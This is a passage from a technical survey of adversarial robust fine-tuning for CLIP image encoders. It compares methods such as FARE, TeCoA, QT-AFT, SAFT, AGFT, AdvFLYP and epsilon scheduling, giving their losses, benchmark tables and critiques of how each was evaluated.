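FARE's attack perturbs an image so that the encoder being trained gives it a vector as far as possible from the original CLIP's vector for the clean image. The weight update then reduces that distance. The allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so the loss also limits how far clean vectors can drift. TRADES penalises instability similarly, but it compares two outputs of the network being trained, which can drift together, whereas FARE compares against a fixed vector from the original CLIP. The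 encoder being trained starts out identical to the original, so the gradient at the clean image is initially zero and PGD has to start from a random displacement, as it does in TRADES.

Schlarmann and colleagues proved that keeping the vector in place also keeps its similarity to every text t:

$$\left|\cos(\phi_\theta(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\right| \le \frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}\,\left\|\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_0(x)\right\|_2$$

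If the original vector has length 10 and moves by less than 0.05, no similarity changes by more than 0.01, and "dog" still scores higher than "wolf" in the example. The proof works for any two vectors, so it also covers an attacked image whose vector stays that close to the original. Unlike the TeCoA loss, this bound doesn't depend on a particular list of classes, so it also holds for new lists.

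However, it is useful only where the distance is small, and training keeps the distance small only on ImageNet pictures. On the satellite photographs of EuroSAT, a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 had a clean accuracy of 18.3%, compared with 62.6% for the original CLIP and 22.5% for TeCoA. FARE also preserves the original model's mistakes, since it has no labels to correct them. It penalises a shift equally in every direction, whether or not the shift would change any prediction.

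For their main comparison, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 encoder on ImageNet for two epochs with ten-step PGD. They tested it with AutoAttack's two PGD-style attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. The zero-shot columns are averages over 13 datasets.

| Encoder | Training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust at 4/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, robust at 2/255 | Zero-shot, robust at 4/255 |
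|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's advantage is mostly in clean accuracy, where it leads TeCoA by about seven points at both training budgets. TeCoA is far more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training. Under the strongest test, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 leads its TeCoA counterpart by only half a point on the zero-shot datasets. That lead comes almost entirely from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. Both encoders score 50.0% there on clean images, which is about chance, and an encoder that always gives the same answer is hard to attack. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0%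 and TeCoA 30.9%.

Preserving the vectors matters more when another model takes them as input. Schlarmann and colleagues put the encoders into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining its projector or language model, and scored its captions for COCO photographs with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. With the original CLIP encoder, an attack at 4/255 reduced the score from 115.5 to 3.1. With FARE trained at 4/255, the score was 102.4 on clean images and 40.9 under attack, compared with 88.3 and 35.3 with TeCoA. The theorem did not guarantee FARE's success here, because LLaVA uses the patch vectors from an earlier layer, whereas the FARE loss constrains a single summary vector for the whole image.

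### Captions in place of class names

TeCoA's attack depends on the text it targets. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) measured this dependence by attacking 10,000 ImageNet images with different objectives and recording how similar the attacked images were to the clean image, its class name and a detailed caption.

| Aim of the attack | Similarity to clean image | Similarity to class name | Similarity to caption |
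|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Away from the class name (TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Away from the clean image (FARE) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Away from the caption | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Away from the clean image and the caption | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

FARE's attack moves the image vector furthest but separates it less from the class name than TeCoA's does, so part of the movement doesn't help cause a misclassification. TeCoA's attack leaves much of the image's match with the caption intact, so training an encoder only against that attack does little to protect how it represents the colours, backgrounds and other objects that a caption describes.

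The method that Waseda and colleagues built on this finding, QT-AFT (Quality Text-guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning), adds a caption term to the FARE loss. A captioning model first describes every training image in about 50 words, which is roughly the most that CLIP's text encoder can read. If cᵢ is the caption of image i in a batch of N, and x′ᵢ is the attacked image, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\left\|\phi_\theta(x'_i)-\phi_0(x_i)\right\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi_\theta(x'_i),\,\psi(c_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(\phi_\theta(x'_i),\,\psi(c_j))/\tau}}\right]$$

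The right-hand term is the image-to-text half of the contrastive loss used to train CLIP. For each image, the wrong answers are the captions of the other images in the batch, so the term needs no class list. The attack raises the combined loss, and the weight update lowers it.

Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 encoder on ImageNet at 4/255 and tested it at the same budget with two of AutoAttack's losses. They also trained a version with class names instead of captions, which separates the effect of adding text from that of choosing richer text. These are averages over 16 zero-shot datasets, with ImageNet for comparison:

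| Training | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, robust | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 20.0% |
| FARE plus class names | 49.7% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
| FARE plus captions (QT-AFT) | 51.6% | 25.8% | 19.6% |

Adding class names to FARE raised zero-shot robustness by 0.9 points, and replacing them with captions added another 2.5. The 2.5-point gain may be a little high, because the default λ of 10 gave the best average of the four values tested. The other three gave 24.4% to 24.9%, which is still better than class names. On ImageNet, class names worked much better than captions, as expected, since the test uses the same names.

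It is less clear which words in the captions help. Waseda and colleagues concluded that descriptive words matter because robustness fell to 24.3% when they removed adjectives and adverbs. But captions reduced to their nouns, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, scored 25.6%, almost as high as full captions, so differences of one or two points in these tests may be mostly noise. Removing the nouns had a larger effect on a set of textures, where robust accuracy rose from 14.6% to 20.8%. This makes sense because the class names are words like "striped".

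With ViT-L/14, QT-AFT had the highest clean accuracy but the lowest average robustness, at 24.7%, compared with 25.5% for FARE and 25.0% for TeCoA. This order again depends on PCAM. Without it, QT-AFT has the highest average robustness, at 24.3%, compared with 23.5% for FARE and 22.9% for TeCoA. The gain from captions seems real but small, and it requires a lot of compute. Captioning ImageNet took about ten days on two A100 processors, whereas fine-tuning ViT-B/16 took about ten hours on one.

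### Several descriptions per class

Zhang, Huang and colleagues suspected that attacks overfit to the wording of a single template, so they describe each class in several ways, whereas captions describe individual images. They took images of six kinds of animal and used PGD to lower each image's similarity to "A photo of a" followed by the class name. The attack lowered this similarity for every image, but similarity to descriptions written by a language model fell for only 64.8% of them. With a measure that also compares separate patches of the image, it fell for 28.6%.

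This shows that the damage depends on the wording, but the attacks may still have succeeded on the other images. An attack can succeed even when an image's similarity to the right class rises, if its similarity to a wrong class rises more.

Their method is SAFT (Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-Tuning). A language model answers the question of what each class looks like, and SAFT keeps the five answers whose text vectors are closest to that of the class name, mainly to filter out invented details. With M descriptions of class y, the attack then raises

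$$L_{\text{SAFT}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\left(\phi_\theta(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y^{(m)})\right)$$

Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue that this makes a stronger attack because it has to break the match with several descriptions. But averaging doesn't require that, because when all the vectors have length 1, the average of M similarities equals the dot product of the image vector and the average of the M text vectors. The attack therefore moves the image vector away from one averaged text vector, which may still be a better target than a single template. Radford and colleagues used similar averages over 80 templates for prediction.

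The formula also contains no wrong classes. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used their descriptions with the loss of TGA-ZSR, an extension of TeCoA that guides the encoder's attention with text, so comparison with TGA-ZSR best isolates the effect of the descriptions. PMG-AFT, another method in the comparison, adds a term to TeCoA that keeps predictions close to those of the original model (*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, 2026). All the encoders were ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The training and test budgets were both 1/255, and the figures are averages over 15 zero-shot datasets.

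| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.08% | 26.00% | 23.64% |
| FARE | 58.68% | 17.88% | not reported |
| PMG-AFT | 37.42% | 27.54% | 26.69% |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.58% | 31.50% | 28.89% |
| SAFT | 55.27% | 35.35% | 30.06% |

SAFT beats TGA-ZSR by 3.9 points under 100-step PGD but by only 1.2 points under AutoAttack. The standard deviation of SAFT's PGD score across three runs was about one point, so the 1.2-point lead could be due to chance. After one epoch of fine-tuning on the full ImageNet, SAFT scored 30.8% under PGD, slightly below TeCoA's 31.3%, but SAFT's clean accuracy was almost ten points higher.

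The choice of five descriptions also raises doubt. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried every number from one to ten and averaged robust accuracy over Tiny ImageNet and three other datasets. Five descriptions gave 53.2%, but four gave 45.4%, six gave 48.6% and one gave 50.3%. On the same four datasets, TGA-ZSR's template averages 47.1%, which is higher than five of the ten settings. If richer text steadily improved the attack, the scores should not vary this erratically. The researchers also chose the best setting using datasets that appear in the main results, so the reported gain is probably too high.

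The SAFT paper also reports a ten-point lead in robustness over FARE with ViT-L/14. But SAFT's clean and robust accuracies are identical to two decimal places on three datasets, including STL-10 (95.64%) and Oxford Pets (86.64%). This is almost certainly a mistake in the table, so the lead can't be used as evidence.

Another way to use text is to leave both encoders unchanged and learn the prompt. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024) joins the class name to a sequence of vectors and trains those vectors on adversarial examples.

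### Why robustness almost vanishes at 4/255 in one comparison

The appendix to the SAFT paper makes the same kind of comparison at a test budget of 4/255. The zero-shot averages under 100 steps of PGD are 2.31% for TeCoA, 6.47% for PMG-AFT, 7.13% for TGA-ZSR and 8.65% for SAFT. These encoders were trained at 1/255, so the attack was four times as large as any they had seen in training. The low averages are therefore not evidence that robust fine-tuning of CLIP fails at 4/255, a standard budget for ImageNet classifiers.

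Schlarmann and colleagues provide a better test of whether the training budget explains the low figures in the SAFT appendix, because they trained FARE on the same ViT-B/32 architecture at both 1/255 and 4/255. Under attacks at 4/255, the encoder trained at 1/255 had an average zero-shot accuracy of 2.9%, compared with 21.9% for the one trained at 4/255. Training at the larger budget reduced clean accuracy from 60.5% to 48.6%. The SAFT figures therefore show how poorly robustness extends beyond the training budget, and are little evidence of what the four methods could achieve if trained at 4/255.

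### What carried over from classifiers

Robust training of CLIP uses the same PGD, weight update and AutoAttack testing as robust training of single-modality networks. Researchers replaced the random starting weights with CLIP's, the trainable last layer with frozen text vectors, and the label with a class name, a caption or the original image vector. Starting from CLIP's weights keeps the computation low. For two epochs of robust fine-tuning, Schlarmann and colleagues used about 0.2% of the computation needed to train the original model.

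Some of the practical advice on adversarial training also changed. Pang and colleagues had found that weight decay could shift a classifier's robustness by more than five points. Schlarmann and colleagues raised it tenfold in FARE and saw almost no difference, probably because two epochs of small updates are too few for it to have much effect. The learning rate mattered much more. With ViT-B/32, raising it from 0.00001 to 0.0001 increased FARE's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2% and its zero-shot robustness from 21.9% to 23.8%, but lowered its clean zero-shot accuracy from 48.6% to 44.4%. The higher rate would have been better for an ImageNet classifier, but Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower one because they wanted an encoder that still worked on other tasks.

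## Why does robust fine-tuning weaken CLIP on clean images, and what reduces the loss?

A CIFAR-10 classifier can lose clean accuracy only on its ten classes. CLIP can lose accuracy on the classes used in fine-tuning, and it can also lose the match between images and texts for classes that fine-tuning never used. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, provide figures for both. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder on ImageNet at a budget of 1/255, then tested it on clean images from ImageNet and 14 other datasets:

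| Training | ImageNet | Average of 14 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.5% | 66.7% |
| TeCoA | 63.5% | 56.5% |
| TGA-ZSR | 71.0% | 53.9% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.6% | 59.6% |

TeCoA and TGA-ZSR gained accuracy on ImageNet but lost it on all the other datasets, and TGA-ZSR had both the larger gain and the larger loss. PMG-AFT, which keeps predictions close to the original model's, lost accuracy on ImageNet but lost less than they did on the other datasets.

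Adversarial fine-tuning can raise CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet because it also gives the model ImageNet labels, which it never had before. This gain hides the accuracy usually lost in making a model robust. A fairer baseline for the ImageNet column would be CLIP fine-tuned with the same labels on clean images. FARE shows the loss more directly because it uses no labels. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy on both ImageNet and the zero-shot datasets. Labels are therefore not the only cause of the loss on unseen classes, though they seem to make it worse.

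### How hard labels distort other classes

A hard label puts all the probability on one class. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class k is pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training therefore pushes down hardest on the score of the wrong class with the highest predicted probability, which is often the class most closely related to the correct one.

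Suppose the training list contains only "dog", "wolf" and "truck", and a photograph labelled "dog" shows a husky. These invented similarities show what fine-tuning might do:

| Text | On the training list | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| wolf | yes | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| truck | yes | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| husky | no | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| poodle | no | 0.23 | 0.24 |

CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, which gives probabilities before fine-tuning of 88% for "dog", 12% for "wolf" and under 0.1% for "truck". Fine-tuning therefore pushes down the similarity to "wolf" more than 100 times as strongly as the similarity to "truck". The model can easily lower the similarity to "wolf" by ignoring the pointed ears and thick grey fur, but these features also distinguish a husky from a poodle. After fine-tuning, the probability of "dog" is above 99.9%, so the training loss is almost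 zero, but the model gives the wrong answer when a user later asks for the breed.

Cui and colleagues found this kind of distortion in real encoders. For each image, they compared the fine-tuned model's five most likely classes with the original CLIP's five, and divided the number of classes in both lists by the number in at least one. For TeCoA, this ratio averaged 48.0% on clean images, equivalent to a little over three shared classes out of five, and 43.0% on attacked images.

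Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, add that fine-tuning on class names pairs every image of a class with the same sentence, whereas CLIP originally learned from a separate text for each image. They also note that changing CLIP's weights can worsen its performance on new data even when the training images are clean. Some of the loss may therefore come from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset and have little to do with the attacks.

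### Training towards the original model's predictions

AGFT (Alignment-Guided Fine-Tuning), the method of Cui and colleagues, replaces the hard label with the original CLIP's probabilities for the clean image. If s⁰ₖ is the original model's similarity between the clean image and text k, the target for class k is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{\gamma s^0_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma s^0_j/\tau}}$$

The loss is the cross-entropy between these targets and the new encoder's predictions for the attacked image. The attack raises this loss and the weight update lowers it. The derivative for class k becomes pₖ − qₖ, so training stops lowering the probability of "wolf" once it reaches its target.

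The factor γ softens the targets. Cui and colleagues set it to 0.4 and raised the multiplier 1/τ from 100 to 180, so the multiplier for the targets is 0.4 × 180 = 72. For the husky photograph, the targets are about 80% for "dog", 19% for "wolf" and 0.5% for "truck". The new encoder predicts with the full multiplier of 180, so it can match the targets only if the gaps between its similarities shrink to 0.4 times their original size.

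The measurements agree closely with this. The gap between an image's highest similarity and its average similarity was 0.075 in the original CLIP, 0.073 with TeCoA and 0.029 with AGFT, which is 0.39 times the original. AGFT therefore changes the similarities themselves more than TeCoA does, and preserves mainly their relative sizes. The overlap between the lists of five likely classes rose to 62.5% on clean images and 56.1% on attacked ones. Preserving relative sizes is enough for zero-shot classification, which depends only on the order of the similarities. It may not be enough for a language model that reads the image vectors directly, and Cui and colleagues tested only classification.

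AGFT's clean accuracy was 60.1% on ImageNet and 61.4% on the other 14 datasets, where it beat TeCoA by about five points. Most of the improvement came from the soft targets. Averaged over all 15 datasets, training on the original CLIP's predictions without further softening gave 61.0% clean accuracy and 45.1% under 20-step PGD, compared with 56.9% and 38.5% for TeCoA. Changing γ and τ added another 0.4 points to clean accuracy and 1.5 points to accuracy under PGD.

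Some of the lead over TeCoA may come from tuning, though. Cui and colleagues used TeCoA's published settings but chose γ and τ from a grid of values by comparing results on the test datasets. For PMG-AFT, changing only the learning rate moved clean accuracy between 53.9% and 59.8%.

The robustness gain also depends on the attack. The strongest competitor was GLADIATOR (2025), which adds noise to the image features during training and encourages them to vary in more directions. AGFT led it by 3.1 points under PGD but by only 0.9 under the test Cui and colleagues call AutoAttack, which uses only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. AGFT's score fell by 3.8 points between the two tests, while no other fine-tuned model lost more than 1.6.

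A likely reason is that AGFT makes the model much less confident. Its average confidence on clean images was 24%, compared with 64% for the original CLIP. At low confidence, an attack based on cross-entropy pushes the image towards many wrong classes at once, while a stronger attack concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong class. The two missing attacks could lower the score further.

### Training on web images and their captions

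Xing and colleagues argue that robust fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training. ImageNet is only a proxy for the tasks CLIP will face, and its images and texts differ from those in CLIP's original training data. Their method, AdvFLYP, replaces ImageNet with one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of web data, and uses CLIP's contrastive loss instead of a classification loss.

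The attack also changes, because every image in a batch counts as a wrong match for the other images' texts. PGD therefore perturbs all 256 images jointly to raise the loss of the whole batch. The update then trains the image encoder to match each attacked image with its own text, while the text encoder stays frozen. When Xing and colleagues trained the text encoder as well, clean accuracy fell by two points and robust accuracy by almost four.

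A fuller version adds two penalties. The feature penalty keeps the fine-tuned encoder's vector for an attacked image close to its vector for the clean image and to the original CLIP's vector for the attacked image. The logit penalty does the same with the predicted probabilities. The original CLIP's output for an attacked image is a strange reference, because it may be wrong. FARE and AGFT instead use the original model's output for the clean image.

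These are averages over 14 datasets for ViT-B/32, trained and tested at 1/255:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with feature penalty | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP with logit penalty | 53.9% | 37.4% |
| AdvFLYP with both | 55.8% | 37.7% |

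Without penalties, AdvFLYP beats TeCoA by almost three points on both clean accuracy and robustness. PMG-AFT is equivalent to TeCoA with the logit penalty, so the fairest comparison is with AdvFLYP using only that penalty, which is 3.5 points more robust than PMG-AFT but 0.4 points less accurate on clean images. The feature penalty recovers 3.2 points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

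Xing and colleagues also tested TGA-ZSR, but its result is hard to believe. It scored 37.9% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. Zhang, Huang and colleagues had measured 28.9% under AutoAttack for a version trained on Tiny ImageNet. One of the implementations may have been faulty.

The contrastive loss alone does not explain the improvement. When Xing and colleagues used it on ImageNet with class names, clean accuracy was 51.7% and AutoAttack accuracy 31.2%, about the same as TeCoA. However, this test puts the loss at a disadvantage because it treats some correct texts as wrong answers when images in a batch share a class. In a random batch of 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes, about 22% of images share a class with at least one other. Captions written by a language model avoid this problem, and contrastive training on ImageNet with them gave more robustness than existing methods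 but less than training on web data. Both the individual texts and the wider range of web images therefore seem to help.

More web data steadily improved both clean and robust accuracy. Larger batches raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. Xing and colleagues suggest that larger batches make it harder to optimise all the perturbations together with PGD, which would leave the encoder with weaker training examples.

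AdvFLYP does worse on ImageNet itself. With both penalties, its clean accuracy was 52.4%, against 59.8% for the original CLIP and 61.7% for PMG-AFT. Its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was eight points below PMG-AFT's. On four datasets of unusual ImageNet-style pictures, including sketches and artistic renderings, it was about one point more robust than PMG-AFT on average. Someone who only needs ImageNet's classes would do better to train on ImageNet.

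### Using weaker examples from the attack's path

PGD produces a series of intermediate images before its final perturbation, and ordinary adversarial training discards them. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2025) use them in *Improving Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*. Each of their "path simplices" is a triangle whose corners are the clean image and two consecutive points on PGD's path. The method trains the encoder to give stable predictions throughout these triangles, and it uses a formula to avoid the heavy computation of sampling many points from each one.

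An intermediate image is a weaker adversarial example than the final one, so the path method, like a curriculum, trains on both weak and strong examples. However, a curriculum moves from weak examples to strong ones during training, while the path method uses the whole range throughout. In this respect it is closer to the batch mixing of Cai and colleagues, which kept weak attacks in every batch to prevent forgetting.

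Weak examples in a curriculum also have a different purpose, as they are meant to make early training easier. Points along the path give the encoder information about where its predictions begin to change, which could help even in the last epoch, when a curriculum would be using only strong attacks. Neither Cui and colleagues nor Xing and colleagues included the method in their experiments, so its results are hard to compare with those of AGFT or AdvFLYP.

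### Changing only the first layers

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more radical way to protect clean accuracy by leaving all of CLIP's weights unchanged. They replaced the parts of the original CLIP one by one, from the input upwards, with those of a FARE encoder. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, replacing the layer that turns image patches into vectors raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first block's attention module, where patches exchange information, raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little. On a flower dataset, replacing more of the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

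FARE's patch layer responded more to broad shapes and less to fine detail than the original CLIP's. The output of FARE's first attention module hardly depended on the image. Its outputs for a plain white image and each of 500 random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

Their method, R-Adapt, imitates both changes. It blurs the image slightly to remove fine detail, then replaces the first attention module's output h with

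$$\hat{h} = \alpha A + \beta h$$

where A is a fixed set of values, the same for every image. In one version, A comes from a FARE encoder's response to a white image, with α = 1.2 and β = 0. The module then adds no information about the picture, which reaches the later layers only through a connection that bypasses the module. Another version, R-Adapt⁺, learns A from 2,000 adversarial images and sets α to 0.8 and β to 0.2.

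Averaged over 16 datasets, R-Adapt⁺ had 67.0% clean accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the original CLIP and 56.2% for FARE. R-Adapt⁺'s small loss is believable because its deeper layers are unchanged. The robustness figures are much harder to accept. In a table labelled "AutoAttack", R-Adapt⁺ scored 57.2% at 4/255 and FARE 52.8%, but the test used only AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD. Under standard PGD, R-Adapt⁺ scored 53.5% and FARE 53.7%.

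Even these scores are suspiciously high. FARE lost only 2.5 points under PGD, but in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, which used the same budget and a different but overlapping set of datasets, it fell from 61.1% to 32.4%. R-Adapt⁺ supposedly kept 64.0% accuracy on ImageNet, more than the 62.12% of the most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench. A slight blur and a constant learned from 2,000 images are unlikely to achieve that.

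Nie and colleagues do not say whether they computed their attacks through the blur and the fixed values. The results look like those of attacks computed on the original CLIP and then transferred to the other models, which would reduce the original to 0% and barely affect FARE. The paper's separate results for the other AutoAttack components add to the doubt, because the undefended CLIP kept 27.7% accuracy under FAB at both 2/255 and 4/255, although gradient attacks had reduced it to almost 0%.

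The same problem could affect the layer experiment. If the attacks were computed on the original CLIP, replacing its first layer might stop them from transferring without making the model robust. The hypothesis that robustness and clean accuracy depend on layers at different depths therefore still needs to be tested with attacks computed on each modified model. The measurements of the early layers don't depend on the attack, and they suggest that robust fine-tuning changes these layers a great deal.

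### A smaller trade-off or a different point on the curve?

A method can look better simply because it gives up some robustness for clean accuracy, as FARE does in Xing and colleagues' tests. To show a smaller trade-off, it has to improve one without lowering the other. AGFT and AdvFLYP are the easiest pair to check, because both papers used ViT-B/32 at 1/255 and share 13 datasets and three baselines. One of the baselines, TGA-ZSR, is no help here because its AutoAttack score in Xing and colleagues' tests is so doubtful. The averages below cover only the shared datasets, with AdvFLYP using both penalties:

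| Training | Clean, AGFT paper | Robust, AGFT paper | Clean, AdvFLYP paper | Robust, AdvFLYP paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 67.3% | not reported | 65.6% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 56.7% | 38.6% | 54.7% | 34.4% |
| PMG-AFT | 60.1% | 42.3% | 57.7% | 36.3% |
| AGFT | 61.9% | 43.8% | not tested | not tested |
| AdvFLYP | not tested | not tested | 59.3% | 40.4% |

The robust accuracy columns are not directly comparable between the papers, because Cui and colleagues used two attacks from AutoAttack, while Xing and colleagues report using AutoAttack without listing its component attacks. TeCoA's robust accuracy differs by four points between the papers, which is more than the difference between the two new methods. Within each paper, the new method beats TeCoA by roughly five points on both clean and robust accuracy, and it also beats PMG-AFT on both. AGFT recovers about half of the clean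 accuracy that TeCoA loses, and AdvFLYP recovers about two fifths.

These results are decent evidence of a smaller trade-off at 1/255, although each comes from the group that proposed the method. The trade-off remains, however, as different settings of AGFT ranged from 63.2% clean accuracy with 33.3% under PGD to 60.7% with 47.1%.

The case is weaker at a budget of 4/255. Xing and colleagues tested at this budget but describe training only at 1/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.0% for AdvFLYP with both penalties and 2.5% for TeCoA. Cui and colleagues trained at 4/255. Over 15 datasets, AGFT reached 49.5% clean accuracy and 21.3% under the two attacks, compared with 41.7% and 19.8% for TGA-ZSR, the next best. But the original CLIP had 66.2% clean accuracy on these datasets, so AGFT still lost almost 17 points.

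They did not compare AGFT with FARE, which also trains without labels. Schlarmann and colleagues' ViT-B/32 version of FARE, trained and tested at 4/255, had 48.6% clean and 21.9% robust accuracy on their 13 datasets. The datasets differ, but the scores are close enough that AGFT may have no advantage over FARE at this budget.

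## Does a curriculum help when the starting point is CLIP?

Robust fine-tuning of CLIP normally uses a fixed perturbation budget throughout, and Cui and colleagues describe 1/255 as the standard protocol. Raising the budget gradually had made almost no difference in networks trained from scratch, but those networks had no pretrained features to damage. CLIP starts with features learned from hundreds of millions of images, and strong attacks in the first epochs could damage them before the network has learned its new task.

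There is good evidence that a curriculum helps when CLIP's image encoder becomes part of an ordinary classifier, where gradually raising the attack budget increased average robust accuracy by more than 30 points. The evidence for a curriculum based on FOSC is much weaker. Neither direct test measured zero-shot classification on new classes, which most robust fine-tuning of CLIP tries to preserve.

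### Late learning under a fixed budget

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) studied non-robust backbones, which are models pretrained without adversarial examples. Almost all widely used public models are of this kind, but earlier work on robust fine-tuning had mostly started from robust ones. Ngnawé and colleagues added a classifier layer with random weights to each backbone and trained the whole network on a small dataset, such as photographs of bird species or car models.

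With a fixed budget, the networks often learned these tasks badly. Ngnawé and colleagues call this suboptimal transfer: clean accuracy ends up well below what ordinary fine-tuning achieves from the same backbone. They measured it on two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, pretrained on labelled images. Even a budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and 4/255 lowered it by at least 10% on every dataset.

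In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. With adversarial perturbations of 4/255, it took about 10 of the 50 epochs to pass 5% on Caltech256, about 25 on Stanford Cars and more than 30 on FGVC-Aircraft, whose 100 classes look very alike. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy (correlation above 90%), but the correlation alone proves little because a run that never learns has both the longest delay and the lowest accuracy.

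The losses suggest why learning stalls. For the first 20 epochs of fixed-budget training on Cars, Swin's loss was almost the same on clean and attacked images. A network that gives nearly the same answer for every picture would show this pattern, because changing the pixels would make little difference. Giving each of the 196 car models equal probability produces a loss of ln 196, or about 5.3, with or without an attack, and a new classifier layer starts near this point. Ordinary fine-tuning moves away from it by lowering the clean loss, but in the same experiment this raised the loss under attack, so training at full strength works against the changes that would let the network tell the cars apart.

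### A budget that starts at zero

The remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose, Epsilon-Scheduling, lets the network learn the task before it has to resist attacks. If ε_g is the target budget, the budget at epoch t is

$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \varepsilon_g & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

They call this a two-hinge schedule because its graph bends at T₁ and T₂. With T₁ = 12, T₂ = 37 and a target of 4/255, the budget at epoch 24 is 4/255 × 12/25 = 1.92/255. It reaches 4/255 at epoch 37 and stays there until training ends at epoch 50.

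Ngnawé and colleagues chose both values from their hardest case, Swin on Aircraft. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 90% of its final validation accuracy by epoch 11, and learning under a fixed budget began around epoch 37 on average. They used the same schedule for every backbone and dataset, so the results do not depend on tuning it for each task.

The main experiment covered six backbones and five datasets. Four of the backbones had learned from labelled images. The other two were the image encoders of CLIP models, one a ViT and the other a ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional network. Both CLIP models had learned from LAION-2B, a public collection of web images and their texts. The attack was APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, with seven steps in training and ten in testing. These are averages over the five datasets, trained and tested at 4/255:

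| Backbone | Fixed budget, clean | Fixed budget, robust | Schedule, clean | Schedule, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 37.29% | 16.89% | 70.96% | 22.66% |
| Swin | 56.40% | 32.08% | 79.78% | 39.50% |
| ConvNeXt | 61.14% | 37.59% | 84.05% | 45.69% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.26% | 16.99% | 67.76% | 20.13% |
| CLIP ViT | 12.73% | 5.74% | 73.77% | 39.14% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 24.09% | 14.38% | 80.74% | 49.09% |

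The CLIP backbones did worst with a fixed budget and gained most from the schedule. On Cars, the schedule raised the CLIP ViT's clean accuracy from 4.90% to 86.70% and its robust accuracy from 3.00% to 58.60%. On Caltech256, the same model's clean accuracy rose from 31.91% to 74.83% and its robust accuracy from 15.49% to 46.64%.

For the supervised backbones, the curriculum mainly improved clean accuracy. The supervised ViT's clean accuracy on Caltech256 rose from 68.14% to 78.73%, but its robust accuracy barely changed, from 41.64% to 41.69%. On a set of dog breeds, its robust accuracy fell by more than four points. The fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy than the curriculum in nine of the 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, all with supervised backbones.

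It is unclear why CLIP needs the schedule more. The two ViTs have the same size and layout, but the supervised one was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images and the CLIP one on about two billion. CLIP's greater need could come from learning with text, the amount of data or the fine-tuning settings.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, fixed training failed almost completely, leaving the CLIP ViT with average accuracies of 8.59% on clean images and 3.13% on attacked ones. The schedule raised these to 68.62% and 24.94%, which made the network usable, though it still misclassified about three quarters of the attacked images.

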